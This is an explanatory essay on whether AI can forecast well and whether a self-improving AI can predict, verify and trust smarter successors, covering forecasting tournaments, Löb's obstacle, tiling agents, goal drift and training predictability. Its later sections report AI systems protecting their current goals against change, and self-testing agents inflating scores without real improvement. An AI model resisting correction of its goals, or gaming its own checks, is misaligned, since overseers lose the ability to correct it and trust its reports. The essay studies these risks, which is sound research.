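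Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because ForecastBench last collected superforecasts in 2024, so AI systems that keep improving are compared with old human forecasts on different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its statistical link between the two sets of questions gets weaker over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters also object that, with so many AI systems entering, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

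For market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, so a system could do well just by copying it. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Narayanan and Kapoor might take this as a sign that the markets, which pool the views of many traders, already reflect most of what anyone can know. It could also mean that nobody has yet answered enough questions to distinguish a small advantage from luck.

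### Bots against professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In each of its tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same new questions as the AI bots, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares this bot team with the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

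| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

Until mid-2025 the bots showed no clear progress against the professionals, but by spring 2026 most of the gap had closed. The spring comparison covered 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus found that the bots trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and led on numerical ones, though the samples were small. In the latest results, which Wilson (2026) published on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the two teams were practically level.

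The best individual forecasters in both seasons were still human. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. In a separate public contest, the Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reversed his earlier judgement that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with one of the companies that build such bots.

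Cowen's guess was therefore much better than Silver's. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not pull clearly ahead, and on these tests it hasn't so far. But AI would be near parity at this stage whether it was approaching a ceiling or passing the human level on its way up. Chess programs were about as good as the world champion before they surpassed him. There would be evidence of a ceiling if the bots kept improving in other ways while their lead over the professionals stayed near zero, but two seasons are too few to tell.

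The results of the spring tournament suggest that forecasts could still improve. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins on the rest. Whenever the two teams gave different probabilities, at least one had missed the best estimate the available information allowed. Someone who knew which team to trust on each question would have beaten both, though we can't tell from the scores by how much.

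### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the near future. The questions in the spring Metaculus tournament resolved within about five months, and a system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after entering. No tournament has compared today's AI systems with superforecasters on five-year questions, and by the time such questions resolved, the systems would be long out of date.

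The main evidence on forecasts many years ahead is older and discouraging. Before the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock spent some fifteen years studying experts' long-term political and economic forecasts, and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein, whom Sotala quotes, concluded that such forecasting is impossible. As an example, they suggested that the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody can know, if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

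Their example is persuasive about the detailed course of history. The experts' failure to beat newspaper readers is weaker evidence, because it doesn't prove that nobody could. Intelligence analysts with secret information might have seemed as accurate as anyone could be on one-year questions until amateurs did better. Still, Barak and Edelman's view is most plausible over such long periods, and the 2026 results don't count against it there.

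The tests also consist mostly of questions about what will happen, while a planner needs to know what would happen if it took a given action. In about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI still trailed the best superforecasters on them. The institute is measuring this with the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

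### Forecasting AI itself

Forecasters have been noticeably worse at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

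Todd expected faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

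Some forecasts about AI were accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. But the same respondents' forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low.

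The most aggressive forecasts erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a rapid takeoff published in 2025. They later revised the estimate to about 75 percent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that projections from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. In one such projection, the tasks that AI completes with 80 percent reliability were 33 times as long as in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as in Google's. AI could therefore exceed nearly everyone's forecasts of its test results and still be much less capable at real work than some people expected.

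Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. He gave too much weight to the possibility that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow down again. He also misread benchmark scores, on which a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. His forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes, so at least some of the error was avoidable using public information.

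Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

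## Can an agent foresee what a smarter successor will do?

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress had to judge the systems from outside. An AI designing its own successor would know far more, since it could read the successor's code and test it on sample problems. But it would still be forecasting something more intelligent than itself, and no agent can completely forecast even its own behaviour. The reasons are logical and would hold in a world without chaos.

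### Why no machine can fully predict itself

No program can correctly forecast the behaviour of every machine that can run the program and read its forecast before acting. For example, an engineer could build a machine that shows either a red or a green light at noon. At eleven o'clock the machine runs the forecasting program on itself, and at noon it shows the colour the program didn't forecast, so the forecast is always wrong. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and Turing's 1936 proof about whether programs finish uses the same trick.

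This machine is not chaotic. It has two possible outputs, the engineer knows its starting state exactly, and no small error grows into a large one. But the argument assumes that the machine gets the forecast before it acts. Someone with a faster computer and a different program could simulate the whole machine, including its internal forecast, and predict the right colour without telling the machine. So every forecasting program is wrong about some machine, though another program can predict that machine correctly.

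The philosopher Karl Popper made a related argument in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950). He argued that a calculating machine that obeys Newton's laws could not answer every question about its own future. Part of the difficulty is that a complete forecast requires a complete description of the machine's present state. Recording the description changes the machine's memory, so the description is out of date before it is finished. Popper's argument assumes that the machine needs full and current information about itself, but a rough forecast of what it will be doing tomorrow requires much less.

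Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the wider difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and whose model of that world must fit inside it. Such an agent can describe its own code more easily than its full state. Short programs called quines print their own code in full, so a program can contain a complete description of its code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to construct a program that runs its own code inside a simulated computer. But if a program always simulated itself to the end before doing anything else, the simulated copy would also begin by simulating itself, and so on forever. A program can therefore have access to all its code and still be unable to predict what it will do.

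The physicist David Wolpert derived a more general limit in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), without assuming particular laws of physics or any cap on computing power. It applies to devices that answer yes-or-no questions about the world, whether by measuring, remembering or predicting. Suppose someone asks device A, "Will B answer yes?" and asks device B, "Will A answer no?" The two answers must be the same if A is right and different if B is right, so A and B cannot both be right. The two devices therefore cannot both reliably predict each other, provided that people are free to put either question to either device. An AI might be able to predict its successor, or the successor might be able to predict the AI, but not both.

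Computational irreducibility limits how quickly a system's behavior can be predicted. Someone who knows the interest rate can use one formula to calculate a savings account's balance in a thousand years, without working through the years in between. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems, including some with very simple rules, allow no such shortcut. The only way to find out exactly what such a system will do is to carry out every step. This is true even if the forecaster knows the starting state perfectly, whereas forecasts of chaotic systems are limited by measurement error.

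Wolfram relied mostly on experiments in which he found no shortcut, not on a general proof. His claim also concerns exact forecasts by a forecaster no faster than the system itself. A faster computer could carry out the same steps sooner, and a forecaster might need less detail. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, quoted in computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), found that the large-scale behavior of some irreducible systems can be predicted by ignoring the small-scale detail.

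These results all rule out perfect prediction, but none of them gives an error rate. An AI could predict its own behaviour correctly 999 times in 1,000 without contradicting any of them.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that people cannot predict the decisions of a superintelligence. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
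2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

He repeated the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). If the proof is valid, it should also apply to an AI trying to predict a smarter successor.

The proof rules out only predicting every decision. A beginner might predict a third of a grandmaster's moves without being able to play as well. Some moves are easy to predict, since a player in check may have only one legal reply, and almost anyone would recapture after losing a queen. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict a system's actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. So the proof is compatible with an AI foreseeing many of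 its successor's actions.

The claim that an agent can't predict what a smarter successor will do needs a time limit. A reader's comment on *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI safety and mathematics, points out that a person could in principle predict a chess program's moves by working through its calculations on paper. The predictions would be perfect even if the person were not a great chess player, but they would take far too long. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second. A person examining one position per second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Similarly, a slow AI with a copy of its successor's code could predict the successor's actions, but only much more slowly than the successor acts, unless it also had the successor's hardware.

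If the AI did have the hardware, the simplest way to predict the successor would be to run it. Doing so in a sealed test environment could be useful, but the results would cover only the situations tested. The AI would also have to run the successor before deciding whether that was safe.

A smarter agent has little room to surprise people in games they already play perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe. Arbital therefore restricts the principle to problems too complicated for anyone to solve perfectly.

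Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow from his proof. A guarantee can cover all of a system's actions even if nobody can predict them. For example, Deep Blue's programmers could ensure that it would never play an illegal move, even though they didn't know which legal moves it would choose. However, the rules of chess are short and complete, and nobody has written a comparable list of everything an AI should not do.

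### Predicting the result without the moves

When the young Vernor Vinge proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named a less discouraging idea after Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that people facing a smarter agent become less sure of what it will do but more sure of the outcome.

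Chess ratings make this precise. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over 100 games, the stronger player should therefore score about 91 points. A spectator who plays no better than the weaker player can make this forecast in seconds, while having little idea what the stronger player's next move will be. If the lead grows to 800 points, the expected score rises to 0.99, and the moves probably become even harder for the spectator to guess.

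A spectator can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that lead there. Arbital explains this with a thought experiment. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. A move that the spectator thought very unlikely is probably a strong one the spectator missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

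The difference is that the spectator knows Deep Blue chooses its moves to win, and a list of probabilities for its next move doesn't include that knowledge. Someone who could calculate every possible continuation of the game wouldn't need that knowledge, but no spectator can do this.

Vingean uncertainty is a good reply to the claim that nobody can know anything about a smarter agent. It is much less reassuring about safety, because observers can be confident only about the results the agent is steering towards. A chess spectator can be nearly certain who will win without knowing how many pawns will be left on the board. Similarly, people might correctly predict that an AI would reach its goal but have no idea what it would do to everything else along the way.

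The spectator usually also has to know what the agent is trying to do, though Arbital argues that there are exceptions. Explorers who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. But this shows only that the machine's designers were competent, and an AI deciding whether to build a successor needs to know the successor's aims. Bostrom, in a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, suggested that people could narrow down the long-term future by asking what values the creators of the first superintelligence would want it to have. This works only if the creators succeed in giving it those values and each system passes them on to the next.

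### From prediction to trust

An AI therefore doesn't have to simulate its successor, but it does need a good reason to trust it. As Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers knew how the program searched through possible games, and concluded that it was designed to win and would play well. They could approve the design without knowing which moves it would play against Kasparov.

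Yudkowsky calls an agent's reasoning about a smarter successor Vingean reflection. A self-improving agent has to reason this way, but the term doesn't explain how. Expected utility maximization, the textbook method for making decisions, isn't much help. An agent using it lists the available actions, works out the likely results of each and chooses the best. To evaluate a successor this way, the agent would seem to need a forecast of what the successor would do in each situation, and it can't make that forecast for a successor smarter than itself.

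The researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares drew this conclusion in work summarized in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. A proof can cover every action at once, just as a proof about all even numbers covers numbers nobody has written down. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real AI systems would rely entirely on proofs, but they saw proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a smarter agent. A theorem from 1955 creates a problem for this model.

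### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, that is strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and arithmetic can encode strings as numbers. Write □P for "T proves P". The logician Martin Löb showed that

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

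The statement □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only if it can also prove P. So if T proved the statement for even one false P, it would also prove that P.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then P."

1. Suppose that T proves L. T can also check that proof, so it proves that it proves L. Combining these two facts with what L states, T proves P. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves that if L is provable, then P is provable.
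2. Now suppose that T also proves □P → P. Together with step 1, this gives a proof in T that if L is provable, then P is true.
3. But that is exactly what L states, so T has proved L.
4. T can check this proof too, so it proves that L is provable. By step 2, it then proves P.

The difficulty for self-improvement appears when an agent, A, acts only if T proves that an action is safe. A is thinking about building a successor, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same T, but runs faster and can find longer proofs. A cannot predict what B will do, so it tries to prove that anything B does will be safe. For any action x, the argument would go like this:

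1. If B does x, then T proves that x is safe.
2. If T proves that x is safe, then x is safe.
3. Therefore, if B does x, x is safe.

A can establish step 1 by reading B's design. Step 2 is the statement □P → P, where P is "x is safe". If T proved step 2 for every possible action, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that every possible action is safe, including blowing up the laboratory, so it would be useless as a guide to safety. If T is a useful guide, A can take step 2 only for actions that T can already prove safe without reference to B. A would have to do B's work in advance, which defeats the purpose of building B.

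This is called the Löbian obstacle. It arises because A's standard of proof is too strict to let it rely on proofs it hasn't seen. B might still be safe, and a human mathematician who trusts T would easily see why. The obstacle doesn't depend on B being smarter either. A would have the same problem proving that its own actions tomorrow will be safe, even if it planned no changes to itself.

### Attempts to prove a successor safe

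One simple remedy is to give the parent a stronger system than its successor. If A's system includes an extra axiom stating that everything T proves is true, then A can trust a successor that uses T. But that successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor. An agent that starts with 100 such axioms stacked can build 100 generations of trusted successors, but each generation can prove less than its parent, when self-improvement is supposed to let it prove more.

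In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for agents that could approve successors as strong as themselves. They called these tiling agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, described two constructions that work mathematically but have peculiar flaws.

One construction uses an endless chain of systems in which each trusts the next under a condition. For the nth system, the condition is that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Any system in the chain can check this condition for a particular n, but none can prove it for all n, which is enough to block Löb's argument. However, the systems also prove that some number does encode such a contradiction, so an agent built this way would believe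 that set theory is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes.

The other construction gives the agent an unknown number, k, of remaining steps. The agent can rely on its successor's proofs as long as k is greater than zero, and k falls by one with each generation. The designers can make the chain of successors as long as they like by starting with a large enough k. But it isn't clear what k would mean to a real agent, or why the agent should believe that k wasn't about to reach zero.

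In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver tried changing what the agent concludes from a proof by adding a notion of "assertible" statements, which has weaker rules than truth. This works well if the successor only thinks and the original agent acts. For an AI modifying itself, that could mean letting it rewrite only certain parts of its own code. Weaver found the problem much harder if the successor acts by itself, as any useful successor presumably would.

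Limiting agents to proofs of a manageable length doesn't remove the obstacle either, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of bounded length, as Critch (2016) proves in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency, but an agent would still need a way to use them to choose a successor.

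A more practical approach is to prove less. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small programming language whose programs can change how the language works. Every change must come with a proof that it preserves what the language could already do, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. The checker accepted a change that made the expression (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4, because adding 1 and 2 still gave 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. Programs can also change the rules for accepting changes, but only with approval from the level above.

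This avoids Löb's theorem because the checker examines an actual proof each time, and people outside the system vouch for the checker. If an AI wanted to replace the checker with one based on a stronger logic, it would have to justify the new one without their help. The proofs also show only that the successor keeps the old behaviour. That may be enough for a programming language, but an AI successor that did everything its parent did could still do something terrible with its new abilities.

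### Probability instead of proof

People don't usually demand proof before trusting someone. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that was very confident in its successor, but without proof, might avoid the obstacle. But ordinary probability theory assumes an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and such an agent would never need a smarter successor to work things out.

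Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works like a market in which a share in the statement "the millionth digit of pi is 7" pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the price of the share serves as the statement's probability. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner that meets this standard eventually learns to trust its own later probabilities, roughly because a trader could otherwise profit from the difference.

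Logical induction provides the sort of self-trust that Löb's theorem denies to proof systems, but its guarantees apply only in the long run. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust*, the early probabilities can be almost anything, because the reasoner hasn't had time to think. The known method is also far too slow to use in practice. And because logical induction is a theory of belief, it doesn't by itself tell an agent which successor to build.

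Demski and colleagues worked on the missing theory of action. They say an agent trusts a later agent if it would not want to modify that later agent, given the chance. They proved several results for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action an agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. The most realistic result covers an agent that knows it will choose by the same rule later, but doesn't know what it will choose. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never does better by modifying itself than by leaving its later choices alone.

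Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. Each modification can change only one later choice. The agent must also know the value of that choice as accurately as if it had already worked it out, like a chess player who knows exactly how good the next move will be before finding it. The theorem describes an agent that is content to keep its present way of deciding, whereas an AI in an intelligence explosion would keep replacing its own with a better one. Demski and colleagues add that no agent can fully learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

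Another proposal comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which studies how to estimate mathematical quantities from incomplete arguments and revise the estimates when new arguments turn up. If a system that works this way found good evidence that a convincing argument for some conclusion existed, it could plausibly lean towards the conclusion without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, because the system's estimates are never certain and can be revised, but that also means they can't give a parent AI a guarantee about its successor.

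### Testing a successor

Developers of self-improving systems have mostly given up on proof. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang compare current systems with computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Current systems instead judge their changes by statistical estimates and benchmark scores. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, but the diagonal argument still applies in another form.

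Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider an automatic test that must approve or reject every proposed successor. An ideal test would approve every real improvement and nothing else. But someone could write a successor that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test approves it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. The proof requires only that programs have no time limit and can contain a copy of the test, and it doesn't depend on chaos or randomness.

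Adding randomness to the test doesn't help. Moser and colleagues show that no test can keep its chance of error to a third or less on every successor, because an ordinary program could then get the right answer every time by working through all the possible coin flips and taking the more likely verdict. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to write a successor that the test gets wrong, but such a successor is still possible.

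A time limit does help, because a test that judges only a successor's first million steps can simulate those steps and be right every time. A successor that tried to run the test inside itself would use up its million steps before getting a verdict. But the verdict covers only those steps, and the successor may behave badly afterwards. If each new generation has to pass the same limited test, small losses after those steps could also add up.

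A test that requires proof makes the opposite mistake. If the proof system is sound, the test never approves a bad successor, but Moser and colleagues show that it must reject infinitely many good ones. Proving that a successor is better may require proving that the old program fails by running forever, and no proof system can establish this in every case where it is true. However, a self-improving AI doesn't need to find every improvement. It can ignore the ones it can't prove as long as enough provable ones remain, though the theorem doesn't show how many of those would be useful.

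Testing can go wrong even when nobody has written a program to defy its tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents that wrote their own tests could raise their scores without improving their real performance. Weaker agents often overwrote useful strategies while continuing to pass easy tests. The agents failed because they lacked an outside standard, not because their successors were too intelligent to predict.

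A parent AI can easily misread even a real improvement in its successor. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, compared two ways for a program to search for repairs to faulty code. When the program learned from each failed attempt, it needed about 10 attempts on average instead of 1,094, but it could solve the same 2,187 problems either way. On a benchmark that allowed only 50 attempts per problem, the program would score much higher with learning than without it, and a parent AI might wrongly conclude that its successor could solve problems that the parent could not.

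Moser and colleagues note that their theorem covers only fully automatic tests, so it doesn't apply to tests that consult a person. But a person might not judge any better, because people reviewing a successor much smarter than themselves would also have to trust it without being able to predict its actions.

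## Would errors build up over repeated self-modification?

A parent AI might judge its successor well and still miss a small change in the successor's aims. The successor would then judge the next system by its own slightly different aims, and it could miss another small change. Over many generations, the outcome depends on whether these errors shrink, add up or compound.

### A simple model of drift

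Let e measure how far a system's aims have moved from the original ones, where 0 means no change and 1 means that nothing useful is left of them. One round of self-modification might then work like this:

e(n+1) = a × e(n) + b

Here e(n) is the deviation after n rounds, a is the factor by which each round multiplies the existing deviation, and b is the new error that each round adds. Nobody has measured a or b for a real AI, and no single number could fully describe a change in aims, so the figures in the table are only illustrations.

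| a | b | Starting deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.01 | Passes 1 after 12 rounds |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0 | Passes 1 after 10 rounds |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | Reaches 1 after 100 rounds |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Settles at 0.05 |

If a is greater than 1, the deviation grows exponentially, like the error in a forecast of a chaotic system, and starting with a smaller deviation helps just as little. In the first row, starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 would delay reaching any given deviation by only six rounds. If a is less than 1, the size of the starting deviation hardly matters. With the numbers in the last row, a system that began at 0.5 would be down to about 0.055 after 20 rounds.

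When a is exactly 1, each system inherits the old errors unchanged and adds its own. The total error reaches 1 after 100 rounds only if all the errors are in the same direction. If their directions are random, they partly cancel, and the typical total after 100 rounds is about 0.1.

An AI could limit the buildup of errors if it had a reliable record of the original aims and checked every successor against that record instead of against itself. Similarly, photocopies get blurrier when each is made from the last one, but a copy made from the original page has only one round of blur. In the model, always going back to the original makes a equal to 0.

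An AI's aims might also fail suddenly instead of drifting. If, for illustration, each round of self-modification carried an independent 1 percent risk of ruining them, the chance of getting through 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 0.1 percent per round, it would be about 90 percent. Over a billion rounds, even a one-in-a-million risk would make failure practically certain.

But the risk need not stay constant. If it were 1 percent in the first round and fell to a tenth of its previous level in each later round, the total would be only about 1.1 percent, however many rounds followed. The risk could fall this way if each system were much better than its parent at checking its own work, but not if the checking itself were flawed, because a system that mislabels its bugs may never find them.

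The risks might not be independent either. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the method of self-modification has a flaw that ruins half of all rounds, and that it is otherwise sound. The risk in the first round is 5 percent. If every round carried an independent 5 percent risk, a run of 100 rounds would almost never succeed, but with this shared risk it would succeed about 90 percent of the time. Ten clean rounds would also cut the chance of a flaw to about one in 9,000. But they would be no evidence against a flaw that only matters once the systems become much more capable.

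### Would an AI protect its goals?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) whether AI systems would behave as intended "even after many generations of self-improvement". He thought that capable systems would try to protect their goals, and explained why in a 2008 talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A better algorithm helps an AI for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly alters its goals could make it act against its present goals for just as long. He imagines an agent that loves books, accepts a change suggested by an arsonist, and then burns them. A sensible agent would therefore study itself closely and write down its goals explicitly before changing anything.

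Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. An agent might have a strange goal that refers to its own goals, such as wanting its goal register to read zero. It might delete parts of its goals to save memory if it expected never to use them. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would hurt its own interests, and let its rivals know so that they would be afraid to harm it. He considered the first two unlikely, but the third could matter whenever several AI systems are in conflict.

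Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the same argument about an AI that wants only paperclips. The AI judges every action, including changes to its own code, by how many paperclips it expects to result. It would reject a change that made it want something else, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks people could in principle design an AI that kept its preferences stable while improving itself, though he expects this to be difficult.

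This is a good reason to expect a capable, goal-directed AI to want to keep its goals, but the AI might not know how. It might be unable to prove that its successor is safe, and an AI that is a neural network may have no explicit statement of its goals to copy.

The argument also concerns an agent's present goals, so an AI whose goals had already drifted would protect the drifted ones. The law professor Peter Salib made this point on the AI Alignment Forum to readers who suggested that an AI could improve in small steps and undo any mistakes. A successor with different goals would not want to undo the change. In the model, protecting present goals makes b small but leaves a at 1. To make a smaller, something has to pull each system back towards the original goals.

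In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) doubts that advanced minds would keep fixed goals. He points out that people's goals shift constantly and only loosely govern what they do. As children grow up, they become interested in different things, rather than only getting better at pursuing what they wanted as toddlers. Goertzel thinks an AI could also develop in this way, through its own learning and its contact with a changing world, but not if it always kept its original goals. He describes such development as "necessarily unpredictable from the perspective of the developing system".

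Goertzel considers a large deviation from an AI's original goals a normal part of growing up and no cause for alarm. He suggests treating those first goals as scaffolding, and building systems that are cooperative by nature instead of trying to guarantee that their goals never change. He also thinks a superintelligent mind is very unlikely to organize itself around something as stupid as making paperclips.

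The comparison with children supports only part of this. Parents can't predict what career a child will choose, but they can be fairly sure that the child will grow up wanting friends, because human biology and upbringing keep development within familiar bounds. Nobody knows what would keep an AI within such bounds as it rebuilt itself. Human goals may also shift partly because people can't inspect or edit them, so human development is weak evidence about a mind that could inspect and edit its own goals. It may be better evidence about today's AI systems, which can't reliably do that either.

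A more hopeful possibility is that an AI with certain goals would correct errors in them. If an AI wanted to do what its developers would want, but had slightly misunderstood them, it would have a reason to ask questions, accept corrections and build a successor that understood them better. Christiano has argued that an AI willing to accept correction could fix flaws in its goals this way, so developers would only have to get close enough to the right goal.

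If so, there must also be a distance beyond which the errors stop shrinking. An invented rule shows the effect:

e(n+1) = e(n)²/0.3

Over three rounds of self-improvement, a system that starts at 0.2 falls to about 0.13, then 0.06, then 0.01, while one that starts at 0.4 rises to about 0.53, then 0.95, then above 1. A moderate difference at the start becomes a large one, and more rounds widen it further.

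If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* gives a reason to worry about an AI that starts with the wrong goals. An AI able to change itself probably will, but not necessarily in ways people would like, because it fixes only what are errors by the standard of its current goals. Some people become kinder as they learn more about themselves, but a serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined might just become more effective at killing.

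### How predictable is training?

AI developers make a successor mainly by training a neural network, so the size of the errors depends partly on how reliably training produces what they intended. Average performance is very predictable. The trend that Kaplan and colleagues found lets developers estimate a large model's prediction error from the errors of much smaller models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI did this using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. But that forecast was about how well GPT-4 would predict text, and a model's aims could change with little effect on its text prediction.

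Two training runs can produce models that score the same on a standard test but behave very differently elsewhere. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the random choices made during this training, and all of them scored about 84 percent on the usual test. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Scores on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

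More recent evidence is somewhat more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten random seeds for each of five sizes. Most runs of the same size developed similarly, though a few went badly wrong. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

Training can also depend chaotically on its settings. A network learns by repeatedly making small changes to its numbers, and a setting called the learning rate controls how large the changes are. If it is too high, training breaks down. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) maps where this happens. Sohl-Dickstein trained tiny networks, most with 272 adjustable numbers, at millions of combinations of two settings, usually the learning rates of two layers, keeping everything else the same.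 He then zoomed in on the boundary between success and failure.

The boundary was fractal, with new detail at every scale across more than ten powers of ten, so near the boundary a change of less than a billionth in a learning rate could decide whether training worked. Sohl-Dickstein found a fractal boundary in all six versions of the experiment, including one with a single training example. He was surprised that training on random batches of data didn't blur the pattern.

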